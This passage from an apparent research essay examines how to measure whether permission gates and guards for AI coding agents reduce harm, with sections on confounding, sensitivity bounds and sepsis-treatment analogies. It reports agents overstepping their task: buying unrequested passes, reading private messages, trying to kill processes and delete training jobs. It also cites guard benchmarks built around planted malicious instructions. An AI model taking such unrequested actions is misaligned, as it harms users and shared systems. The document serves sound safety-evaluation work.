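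People refuse far more often in some other settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The gate sent every action to one group for approval, and only ten to a second group, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group first set a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action.

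| Permission design | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model decides when to ask | 10 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In Yan's study, fewer prompts did not bring more protection. Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, but when asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. These results don't contradict the testers' decline, because 18 prompts are too few to wear people down as 50 might. Participants finished the study, including its questionnaires, in about 11 minutes on average, and Yan assigned some later participants to the third group without randomising. But a refusal rate measured with one group of people, one kind of request and one design is a poor guide to the rate when any of these differ.

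### Guards on fixed transcripts and in running agents

Researchers often test a guard on recorded transcripts, where its decisions don't affect what comes next. This takes few resources and is repeatable, but it can't show what would happen after a refusal. *SafeMCP* (2026) scores several guards this way but evaluates two others in live runs, because they make the agent choose again or remove some of its tools. A block that sends feedback also makes the agent choose again. In *OSGuard* (2026), for example, the agent receives the guard's reason and proposes a revised action from the same state.

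*StepGuard* tests the same guards on transcripts and inside a running agent, so the two sets of results can be compared directly. The table gives each guard's average accuracy on complete transcripts and on single steps. Its last two columns give the share of attacks that succeeded when the guard ran inside an agent, on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the material the agent reads.

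| Guard | Accuracy, complete transcripts | Accuracy, single steps | Attacks succeeding, AgentDojo | Attacks succeeding, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% | 1.2% | 9.3% |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.5% | 79.3% | 12.3% | 15.7% |
| ShieldAgent | 76.4% | 60.8% | 18.1% | 20.0% |
| No guard | – | – | 25.1% | 21.2% |

The ranking on single steps matches the ranking in live runs on both benchmarks, but the ranking on complete transcripts puts ShieldAgent second, while it comes last in the live runs. Single-step scores are the better guide to live results because judging a finished transcript is a different task from stopping an action before it happens.

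Even live runs can mislead if they measure only harm. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, ShieldAgent was the most protective of four guards in live runs, although it had the lowest accuracy on a single-step test of similar requests. It cut the agent's score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 1.3, but the agent then completed only 18.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 70.9% without a guard. ShieldAgent wrongly flags many safe actions, and a guard that blocks nearly everything prevents most harm but makes the agent almost useless.

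The ranking can also depend on which model is the agent. *GRAD* (2026) compares its guard with a rival, using two models as the agent. With DeepSeek Flash, both guards stopped every attack, but the agent finished more harmless tasks under *GRAD*'s guard (75% against 50%). With GLM-5.3-Flash, no attacks succeeded under the rival, compared with 10% under *GRAD*'s guard, and the agent also finished more harmless tasks under the rival (50% against 40%). Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so some of the reversal may be chance.

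Rankings can change even between two sets of fixed transcripts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares 15 detectors of planted instructions, each set to a 1% false alarm rate. One detector caught 72.2% of the attacks on one agent benchmark and 15.2% on another, while a second detector caught 20.1% and 95.2% on the same two benchmarks.

A correct ranking would still not give the team a harm rate. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents a guard for agents that operate phones. The guard intercepted 76.2% of violations in recorded sessions. In live runs of 110 tasks from another benchmark, it reduced fully successful attacks from 13 to 3, a 77% drop that is close to the recorded interception rate. But partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because the benchmark counts an attack as partial if the guard interrupts it before the final step. Attacks with any success therefore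 fell only 16%, from 25 to 21.

The guard's effect on ordinary work also differed from what the recorded sessions suggested. In the live runs, the number of completed tasks rose from 48 to 58. The recorded sessions suggested substantial disruption, because the guard blocked something in 15.7% of harmless tasks. Zhang and colleagues explain that a block does not end the run, and the agent can use the guard's feedback to return to what the user wanted.

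### Effects beyond the flagged sessions

The estimates for log A and log B assume that the 97,000 unflagged sessions would still produce 80 harms with the gate on. If pausing cuts the flagged harms from 120 to 60, as estimated from log B, then 60 extra harms in the unflagged sessions, or about one per 1,600, would cancel the benefit. Several things could cause such an increase.

Sessions often share systems, so stepping in during one session can affect others. Anthropic's gate once stopped an agent that was trying to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. If such jobs belong to other sessions, blocking the command prevents harm in sessions where the gate never steps in. But an agent that stops halfway through changing a shared database may leave a problem for the next session.

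A gate can also affect sessions where it blocks nothing. Auto mode suspends users' broadest permission rules and adds a warning to the agent's context when outside material appears to contain malicious instructions. If an agent's instructions mention a gate, the agent may check its own commands less carefully.

Users also adapt to the gate. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were driving its engineers towards such shortcuts. If people switched the gate off in a quarter of the flagged sessions in log B, those 750 sessions would keep a harm rate of about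 4%, and the flagged sessions would produce 75 harms in total instead of 60. The total could be higher, because people may be most likely to switch a gate off for the work it would interrupt most.

People may also bring different work. Suppose they trust the gate and give the agent riskier jobs, so that it flags 6% of sessions instead of 3%. Even if pausing still holds the harm rate in flagged sessions to 2%, they now produce 120 harms per 100,000 sessions, and the unflagged ones produce about 78. The total is 198, almost the same as the original 200, although the gate works exactly as well as the team had estimated. The total change has two parts:

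total change = effect of the gate on the old sessions + effect of the change in sessions

In this example, the first part is −60 and the second is about +58. Old logs can at best provide the first. The total number of harms also depends on the number of sessions. If the harm rate did fall from 200 to 140 per 100,000 but people ran 43% more sessions, the total would stay the same.

*Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the population they are applied to. Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced it, write D(θ) for the population that results from using a model θ. A model chosen on old data is best for the old population, but that population may change once the model is in use. A common response is to retrain repeatedly on the newest data. They proved that this converges if the population reacts weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is suitably smooth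 and curved. The result is a *stable* model, meaning that θ is the best choice for D(θ). Another model might still do better on the population it would create.

That proof assumes that the outcomes of all cases are known. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies what happens when only some are known, such as when a lender learns only whether the applicants it accepted repay. In the paper's simplest case, every applicant would repay, but the model can raise its score for one group only by lowering it for the other. With everyone's outcomes, the best model scores both groups equally. But if the lender starts by accepting only one group, which makes up 10% of applicants, it sees only that group repay. Retraining then pushes that group's scores as high as the model allows and the other group's as low, even though the population has not changed.

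A team that regularly retrains its gate on the commands it allowed could make the same mistake. Valdrighi and colleagues address it by using actual outcomes for accepted cases and a pessimistic estimate for rejected ones, based on a range for the chance of each outcome. The retrained model then stays within a limited distance of the stable one, and the limit is tighter when there are fewer rejected cases or the ranges are narrower. In simulated lending, this worked almost as well as knowing every outcome. To apply it to a gate, the team would need a credible range for the harm that blocked commands would have done, and would have to revise it as people changed the work they gave the agent.

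## How hidden confounders mislead the comparison

Log B gives a fair estimate of what pausing does because flagged sessions were paused at random. In most real logs, a person chose which sessions to pause, usually for a reason. Someone who knows that a command will reach a live database is more likely to make the agent stop and check than someone working on a test copy. The live database also makes serious harm more likely, so it is a confounder. If the log doesn't show which database the command would reach, the confounder is hidden.

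### A helpful pause that looks harmful

Log C comes from the same agent and also has 3,000 flagged sessions, but users chose when the agent paused. Without a pause, 16% of the 600 high-stakes sessions would end in harm, as would 1% of the 2,400 routine ones. Pausing halves both rates. Users made the agent pause in 400 of the high-stakes sessions but only 200 of the routine ones.

| Flagged sessions in log C | Number | Harms | Harm rate |
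|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, paused | 400 | 32 | 8% |
| Risky, ran on | 200 | 32 | 16% |
| Routine, paused | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Routine, ran on | 2,200 | 22 | 1% |
| All paused | 600 | 33 | 5.5% |
| All ran on | 2,400 | 54 | 2.25% |

The log doesn't show which sessions were risky, so an analyst sees only the last two rows. Harm was more than twice as common with a pause as without one. Yet always pausing would lead to 60 harms in these sessions, compared with 120 if the agent never paused.

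Importance sampling produces the same error. Users paused 600 of the 3,000 flagged sessions, so the analyst estimates a propensity of 20% and gives each paused session a weight of 5. The 33 harms in paused sessions then count as 165, and adding the 80 harms in unflagged sessions gives an estimate of 245 per 100,000 for always pausing, compared with a true figure of 140. For never pausing, the same method gives about 148, compared with a true figure of 200.

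If the 600 paused sessions had run on, 66 of them, or 11%, would have ended in harm. The sessions that did run on had a rate of 2.25%. The observed difference therefore has two parts:

observed difference = effect of pausing in the paused sessions + difference in risk beforehand

+3.25 points = −5.5 points + 8.75 points

The pauses halved the harm in the sessions where people used them, but those sessions were already almost five times as dangerous as the others. Medical researchers call this *confounding by indication*, because the reason for giving a treatment is also a reason to expect a bad outcome.

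### A useless pause that looks protective

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Suppose beginners doing small jobs leave the pauses on, experts working on production systems switch them off, and everyone approves every request the agent makes, so pausing has no effect. The agent pauses in 1,900 routine sessions and 100 risky ones.

Harm occurs in 35 of these 2,000 paused sessions (1.75%) and in 85 of the 1,000 that continue without a pause (8.5%), so pausing seems to prevent about four in five harms. Importance sampling gives about 133 harms per 100,000 sessions for always pausing and 335 for never pausing, although the true figure is 200 for both. A team that hopes its gate works is less likely to question this result than the one from log C.

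### Why more data and better estimators do not help

A larger log narrows the confidence interval around the wrong harm rate. With 600 paused sessions in log C, the 95% interval for the harm rate after a pause runs from about 4% to 8%, which already excludes the 2% rate that would result if the agent always paused. With 60,000 paused sessions, the interval would run from 5.3% to 5.7%.

Doubly robust estimation doesn't help, because both of its parts rely on the same incomplete records. The outcome model predicts 5.5% harm after a pause, which matches log C, so the correction averages zero and the estimate stays at 165 harms in the flagged sessions instead of 60.

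No test on log C can reveal the problem either, because the log would show the same counts if all 3,000 sessions were alike and pausing did raise the harm rate from 2.25% to 5.5%. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, make the general point that no statistic can verify that the records include every confounder. Someone who knows how people made the decisions has to judge whether they do.

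Adjusting for a rough measure of the confounder removes only part of the error. Suppose a classifier labels the sessions in log C as risky or routine and gets 80% of each kind right, whether or not the agent paused. The analyst compares paused and unpaused sessions under each label, then combines the results. Always pausing appears to lead to 130 harms in the flagged sessions and never pausing to about 75, so the pause still looks harmful. At 95% accuracy, the estimates are 82 harms with pausing and 97 without, a reduction of 15 when the true reduction is 60.

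Even a detailed record of the confounder may not be enough if the analysis uses it poorly. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated a machine-learned policy for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots, using a South Korean registry of stroke patients. For the 35,744 patients with a year of follow-up, fitted Q evaluation put the policy 0.0133 ahead of the doctors on a disability score with a range of 1. When Rhee predicted each patient's disability from information recorded before treatment and subtracted the prediction from the outcome, the advantage disappeared, leaving a difference of −0.0004.

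The same patients start treatment under either policy, so subtracting their initial condition from the outcome score should not change the difference between the policies. It did, which suggests that the first estimate included some of that initial condition as an effect of treatment. For 44,894 patients with outcomes after three months, the apparent gain fell from 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). The adjusted score in that comparison also left out separate points for death and good recovery, which may explain part of the drop.

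A team can make the same mistake with an agent if it defines harm by the state of a system when the session ends. Sessions that begin with a broken deployment will often end with one, whatever the agent does. If people also pause more often when something is already broken, pausing will look harmful.

### What decides who is cautious

Users' experience with the agent is one likely confounder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Sessions with automatic approval may therefore look safe partly because the people running them know when to step in.

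The stakes and difficulty of the task can bias a comparison in either direction, depending on whether a person or the agent starts the pause. Anthropic estimated that on its public API, which other companies use to access its models, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. If complex tasks are riskier, human involvement will look more protective than it is, as the useless pause did. But Claude Code itself stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As in log C, these pauses may look harmful even if they help, because they happen more often on difficult work.

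The user's knowledge of the task can also confound the comparison. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate users' expertise in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. About 15% of novice sessions ended in success confirmed by evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. These rates are adjusted for the task's type and value, the month and the user's broad occupation. Experts gave the agent more to do between check-ins and got better results, so a simple comparison would attribute some of the effect of their expertise to less frequent check-ins. The study measured success rather than harm, but expertise could plausibly affect both.

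Some relevant facts never appear in the transcript. A user may know that last night's backup worked, that a colleague is using the same server, or that the customer records are fake. Any of these facts can affect both the decision to pause and the damage a command would do.

Tasks and models also change over time. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying or configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. If a team introduced pauses halfway through that period, comparing sessions before and after would mix the effect of the pauses with the effect of the change in tasks. Anthropic also found that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models and tools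 could explain both trends, even if the interventions did no harm.

An organisation's rules can also confound the comparison. Administrators can set Claude Code's permission mode for a whole company, and Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. A company that chooses a strict gate may also keep better backups and give its agents fewer credentials. Its low harm rate would then be partly due to those precautions.

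A log can easily include the date, the model version, the organisation and the user's number of past sessions, and an analyst can adjust for all of them. But if every session with the new model had pauses and none with the old model did, an analyst can't use the log to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the pauses.

Stakes are harder to record. A model can estimate them from the transcript, but the analyst should give it only the part before the pause. Otherwise, a session that ends with a deleted database will look high-stakes, while one in which a pause prevented the deletion may look routine. Adjusting for such a rating could hide the benefit of pausing.

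### Comparing manual approval with auto mode

All of these problems arise in Anthropic's August 2026 comparison, which found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of reviewed sessions under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. The safety pipeline had selected the sessions in May and June, only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis, and a model then graded them. Manual approval also had the higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

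This supports a limited conclusion in favour of auto mode. Among the reviewed sessions, serious unrequested harm was about 2.6 times as common under manual approval as under auto mode. That agrees with the tester study, in which the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. However, this compares two kinds of check, so it doesn't show how either would compare with no check.

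The reported gap in serious harm between manual and auto mode sessions doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users or their administrators chose the mode in May and June, when auto mode was not yet the default. Suppose serious harm occurred in 10% of reviewed sessions involving production systems and 1% of the others, in both modes. The reported gap would then appear if production work made up 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto mode sessions.

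That would be a large difference in the kind of work, but Anthropic's advice encourages this split, since it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The autonomy study, however, found less human involvement in complex tasks. If people in May and June gave auto mode their harder and riskier jobs, its real advantage would be larger than the observed gap.

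The pipeline's selection of sessions can also make one mode look safer when both are equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including 63 with serious harm. If the pipeline selected 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, and included all 63 harmful ones from each mode, serious harm would appear in 6.3% of the selected manual sessions and 2.4% of the selected auto mode sessions. The gap would arise only because the pipeline selected more harmless sessions in auto mode.

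More generally, the rate of serious harm that the review finds per session is

share of sessions selected × share of selected sessions with serious harm

If the pipeline selected auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times (6.3/2.4) as often as manual ones, auto mode would have more of this harm per session than manual mode. If it selected them less often than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be even larger. Anthropic's post doesn't give the selection rates. Publishing them and grading a random sample of the sessions the pipeline passed over would settle this part of the question.

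The pipeline could well select sessions at different rates in different modes. If it reacts to dangerous attempts, it may select a session in which the gate blocked one. That session counts as harmless because the gate worked, so the lower share reflects a real benefit. If the pipeline reacts to long sessions or unusual commands, it may select many auto mode sessions in which nothing dangerous was likely to happen.

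The way the grader counts harm may also affect the two modes differently. When the classifier blocks an action, the user may respond by asking for it explicitly. The grader could then leave out any harm that follows because the user requested the action, even though the damage is the same.

Auto mode became the default for several Claude Code plans in August 2026, which switched many people to it who had not chosen it. Comparing these users before and after the change would reduce self-selection, but the two periods would still differ because of new models and changes in the users' work. Random assignment would avoid both problems.

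### Sepsis treatment, the longest-studied case

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem when studying sepsis treatment. Doctors give more fluids and vasopressors to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. An analysis that doesn't fully account for severity can therefore make treatment look dangerous.

The AI Clinician, published in 2018, grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and recommended one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours, with 90-day survival as its goal. Its estimated performance under self-normalised importance sampling was better than the doctors'. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) stress in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that they had tested it only on past records and that it was nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

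Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already examined a policy of the same kind. Their test set held 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had received the treatment the policy recommended at every step, and the rest had zero weight in the estimate. Those 25 also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients at every step. If doctors have a 50% chance of following a recommendation at each step, only about one patient in 8,000 will match it for 13 steps in a row.

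In one test, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to outperform all the others. The estimate for this policy gives weight only to patients who received neither treatment. Doctors mostly withhold both from people who are not very ill, and these patients usually survived. The policy would also leave severely ill patients untreated, but the records contain hardly any who went without treatment, so they had almost no influence on the estimate. The result therefore reflects both confounding by severity of illness and a lack of support in the data.

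Learned policies can make the same error. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that theirs tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm rated options doctors had rarely tried as potentially better.

A popular informal check was also unreliable. Some researchers plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the two agreed, which seemed to favour the policy. But Gottesman and colleagues found a similar curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. The curve mostly showed that patients on high doses were more likely to die.

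Critics of the AI Clinician also found that a policy of never treating patients usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the calculation for that policy uses only the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias explained their result. The AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give on average, so it is not effectively a no-treatment policy. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen its recommended action more than 5% of the time.

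That reply does not rule out the bias, because a policy can recommend plenty of treatment and still get its score from unusual patients. Matsson and Johansson found that for one relatively healthy group, the AI Clinician recommended fluids that doctors seldom gave, so the few patients who did get them had large weights. For two other groups, it recommended a combination of doses that the researchers' model of doctors' behaviour never produced, so the estimate could not reflect the effect of that choice.

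Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their disease model predicted 22.47% mortality under the doctors' policy, very close to the actual 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduces outcomes under the old policy, but not that it can predict outcomes under a new one. An outcome model fitted to log C would also reproduce the log's 87 flagged harms exactly, yet it would wrongly predict the harms under a policy of always pausing.

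Methods have become more sophisticated since then, but the overlap between policies is still poor. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose doses that doctors might choose, then used a separate model to select the most promising of eight proposals. They evaluated the resulting policy on 500 held-out patients. Scores ran from −1 for death to 1 for survival, with later outcomes counting slightly less. The doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the new policy and 0.667 for the doctors, a gain of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Fitted Q evaluation also showed a gain, of about 0.12.

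The doubly robust estimate had an effective sample size of 1.9 patients out of 500. One patient carried about two-thirds of the total weight by the end of treatment, and the analysis had to clip 47% of the step-by-step ratios. A model trained only to imitate the doctors had an effective sample size of about 2.5, so the problem isn't specific to ambitious policies. For a policy that chose doses at random, the doubly robust estimate was −1.498, which is lower than the score would be if every patient had died.

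Pei and colleagues regard agreement between the two methods as more informative than either alone, because the methods tend to fail in different ways. But the doubly robust estimate starts from the fitted Q predictions, and an unrecorded sign of severity could bias both in the same direction. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured clinical factors may affect the results and do not present their estimates as treatment effects or changes in mortality. At a second hospital, with 571 patients and a policy restricted to stay closer to the doctors' choices, the estimated gain was 0.058 (interval −0.043 to 0.172).

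## Bounds that allow for hidden confounding

An analyst who can't rule out a hidden confounder can still use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) traces the first formal example to the debate over smoking and lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a hidden factor might explain the link. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues calculated that such a factor would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which seemed implausible.

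Sometimes a strong enough confounder does exist. Observational studies in the 1990s raised fears that nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, caused heart attacks, but randomised trials later found it safe. Doctors had prescribed it for high blood pressure, which is itself a risk factor for heart attacks.

### Limiting the confounder's strength

The most common methods limit how much the hidden factor can change the odds of the logged action, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Write odds(a | x, u) for the odds that the logging policy takes action a in recorded situation x when the hidden factor has the value u. The *marginal sensitivity model* compares them with the overall odds in that situation, which an analyst can estimate from the log:

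1/Γ ≤ odds(a | x, u) / odds(a | x) ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, the hidden factor has no influence on the action. If Γ is 2, the hidden factor can at most double or halve the odds of that action.

An older model, by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, compares two sessions that look the same in the log but have different hidden values:

odds(a | x, u) / odds(a | x, u′) ≤ Γ

Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen describe Rosenbaum's Γ as limiting the diameter of the set of possible odds, and the marginal Γ as limiting its radius around the observed odds. Under the marginal limit, the odds at two hidden values can each differ from the observed odds by a factor of up to Γ, and so from each other by up to Γ². The same Γ therefore allows more confounding in the marginal form.

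In log C, where users chose when the agent paused, they paused 400 of the 600 risky sessions (odds of 2) and 200 of the 2,400 routine ones (odds of 1/11). The odds ratio is 22, which is the confounder's strength in Rosenbaum's form. The overall odds of a pause were 1/4. The odds were 8 times as high in risky sessions and 2.75 times as low in routine ones, so Γ in the marginal form is 8, the larger of the two factors.

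### Working out the bounds for log C

Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*, give a simple recipe for outcomes that either happen or don't. In log C, 33 of the 600 paused sessions ended in harm, or 5.5%. The unknown is q, the harm rate that the other 2,400 flagged sessions would have had with a pause. By Bayes' rule, the limit on the odds of pausing also limits q:

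5.5% / Γ ≤ q ≤ 5.5% × Γ

The share of sessions without harm must also stay within a factor of Γ of 94.5%, but this limit has no effect when harm is so rare. Always pausing would then lead to 33 + 2,400q harms. Applying the same steps to the 2.25% harm rate in sessions that ran on gives the range for never pausing.

| Marginal Γ | Harms if always pausing | Harms if never pausing | Change due to pausing |
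|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 68 | +98 |
| 1.5 | 121 to 231 | 63 to 74 | +47 to +168 |
| 2 | 99 to 297 | 61 to 81 | +18 to +236 |
| 2.44 | 87 to 356 | 60 to 87 | 0 to +296 |
| 4.9 | 60 to 678 | 57 to 120 | −60 to +622 |
| 8 | 50 to 1,089 | 56 to 162 | −113 to +1,033 |

The conclusion that pausing does harm holds until Γ reaches 2.44, the ratio of the two observed harm rates (5.5/2.25). Beyond that, the data are also consistent with a pause that helps. The range doesn't include the true effect, 60 fewer harms, until Γ is about 4.9. An analyst who allowed hidden factors to double the odds of pausing might consider that allowance generous, but would still report that pausing adds at least 18 harms.

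A high threshold doesn't prove a benefit either. The pause in the earlier example had no effect, yet 1.75% of paused sessions ended in harm compared with 8.5% of the others. That apparent benefit would remain at any Γ below about 4.9, but the confounder's odds ratio was 19.

These ranges don't include sampling error. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) accounts for it by recalculating the bounds on many resampled versions of the data. For log C, a standard approximation gives the threshold of 2.44 a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 3.7.

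The calculation is harder with real logs because they have many recorded features. Earlier methods searched numerically for the worst case over weighted outcomes, which could be unstable. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search with a formula and an estimator designed to have the lowest possible variance. Its bounds are *sharp*, meaning that no narrower bounds would be valid under the same assumptions. Suppose half of all paused sessions ended in harm and Γ were 3. The share without harm can't fall below a third of 50%, so the sharp upper limit on harm is 83%, whereas multiplying the rate by 3 would give an impossible 150%. In log C, harm is too rare for sharpness to narrow the range.

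### When the confounder affects several decisions

If a hidden factor can influence every decision in a session, the possible errors multiply across steps. Suppose the log shows an even chance of pausing at each step and the marginal Γ is 2. The true probability of the logged choice could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, so the correct weight for one step is between 0.75 and 1.5 times the calculated weight. After ten steps, the correct weight could be anywhere from 1/18 to 58 times the calculated one.

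*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy example to show how misleading the estimate can become. A hidden factor decides the outcome, and the actions have no effect. With ten decisions and a Rosenbaum Γ of 2, the agent might pause 59% of the time in sessions bound to end in harm and 41% of the time in the others. A single pause is weak evidence of which kind of session it is, but a session with pauses at all ten decisions is 32 times as likely to be a harmful one as a harmless one. Even with unlimited data, importance sampling would put the harm rate at 97% for always pausing and 3% for never pausing, when both are 50%.

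Bounds are much more useful if the hidden factor affects only one known decision. Namkoong and colleagues argue that this is plausible when an expert makes the first choice and staff then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. They tested their bounds on simulated sepsis patients. In the simulation, doctors based the first decision about antibiotics partly on an unrecorded factor, with a Rosenbaum Γ of 5. The bounds could show that giving antibiotics immediately was better as long as the assumed Γ was no higher than 5.6. A simpler method, which multiplies or divides each weighted outcome by Γ, could show this only up to 1.75.

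Their other test compared two ways of helping minimally verbal children with autism to speak. One used a speech device throughout, while the other began with a therapist and added the device for children who responded slowly. In simulated data without confounding, the new bounds supported the second plan up to a Γ of 2.78, compared with 1.32 for the simpler method. Namkoong and colleagues also simulated a case in which the second plan was worse and the confounder had a Γ of 2. The standard estimate still favored it, but the bounds showed that confounding could explain its apparent advantage.

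They leave open how to calculate such bounds when two to five decisions are confounded. *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (2023) derives bounds for any number of periods. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) presents a two-decision model with a separate limit for each decision.

### Fresh and persistent confounders

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) avoids multiplying weights over long-running processes by weighting situations instead of whole sessions. It assumes that switching policies changes how often each recorded situation occurs by the same factor, whatever the hidden variable's value. In one test, the logging policy favoured one of two actions by three to one, with the hidden variable determining which, though it appeared to choose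 evenly between them. With Γ set to 3, the bounds contained the true value in every version of the test.

Their assumption holds if the hidden factor is drawn independently at each step. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) gives the example of a central bank responding to oil shocks, which might reasonably be independent from one quarter to the next. Independent draws average out, so the current recorded situation still contains everything needed to predict the next one. But a patient's income or undiagnosed illness persists, so each past action gives some further information about it.

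Bruns-Smith compared bounds that assume fresh confounders with bounds from Namkoong and colleagues that don't, using test problems where only the first decision was confounded. In one problem, a simulation of a car climbing out of a valley, the old policy scored −18.2 and the new one appeared to score −15.7. The lower bound for the new policy was −16.0 assuming fresh confounders, which is still better than the old policy's score, but −64.5 without that assumption. Some of the gap arises because the two methods define Γ differently. When Bruns-Smith used the same Γ for both, the bounds from Namkoong and colleagues improved in two of the four test problems but remained unusable in the other two, including the car simulation.

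Even confounders drawn anew at each step can leave more uncertainty about a policy's value in longer sessions. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) construct two processes that produce identical logs, so no amount of logged data could distinguish them. Yet the new policy's value differs between the two by an amount proportional to the number of steps.

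*Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) extends fitted Q evaluation to hidden confounders that are drawn anew at each step. It does this by making each round's predictions more pessimistic. For example, if the logged action had a 50% propensity and Γ is 2, the prediction is 75% of the ordinary average plus 25% of the average over the worst third of outcomes. The method works with ordinary regression software, and the paper applies it to hospital records of sepsis patients.

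Most people who use coding agents have habits and circumstances that last throughout a session and usually into the next, such as keeping good backups or working on production systems. These affect every decision to pause and how much damage a command can do. If the log omits them, bounds that assume new confounders at each step may be too narrow, while bounds that allow for persistent confounders may be too wide to be useful.

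Persistent traits can cause errors in an outcome model's estimates even when pauses are random, because the recorded situations leave out something that affects what happens next. Kausik and colleagues show that the error of fitted Q evaluation can grow in proportion to session length even when the logging policy does not depend on the hidden factor. Importance sampling with known propensities does not have this problem, so the estimate from log B is still valid.

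Analysts may be able to infer a hidden trait from long records if the trait stays fixed. Kausik and colleagues hid the diabetes status of simulated sepsis patients, grouped the patients by how their conditions changed, evaluated the new policy within each group and averaged the results. This was much more accurate than ignoring the hidden trait, but it needs long records and groups that behave differently enough to tell apart. A team could try the same with all of a user's sessions. This might identify cautious users, but it would not show whether a particular command was about to reach a live database.

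Another option is to reduce the number of decisions. If users choose between manual approval and an automatic gate when a session starts, the analyst can treat that choice as the only action and apply Γ once. The result would compare the two modes as a whole, so it couldn't show the effect of changing one rule within the gate.

### Instruments, proxies and negative controls

In the bail studies, the random assignment of judges served as an instrument because it could affect outcomes only through the judges' decisions. For a gate, an obvious candidate is the date a company switched it on, but models and tasks may have changed at the same time. Comparing sessions just before and just after the switch reduces this problem. An organisation's default setting is a weaker candidate, because companies that choose strict defaults may also keep better backups. Either instrument fails if people respond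 to the gate by giving the agent riskier work, because the gate then also affects harm through the choice of work.

As with the judges, an instrument alone usually gives only a range for the average effect. If a default of pausing never makes anyone pause less, the analyst can estimate the effect in sessions where the default changed what happened, but not in sessions where users would have overridden the default.

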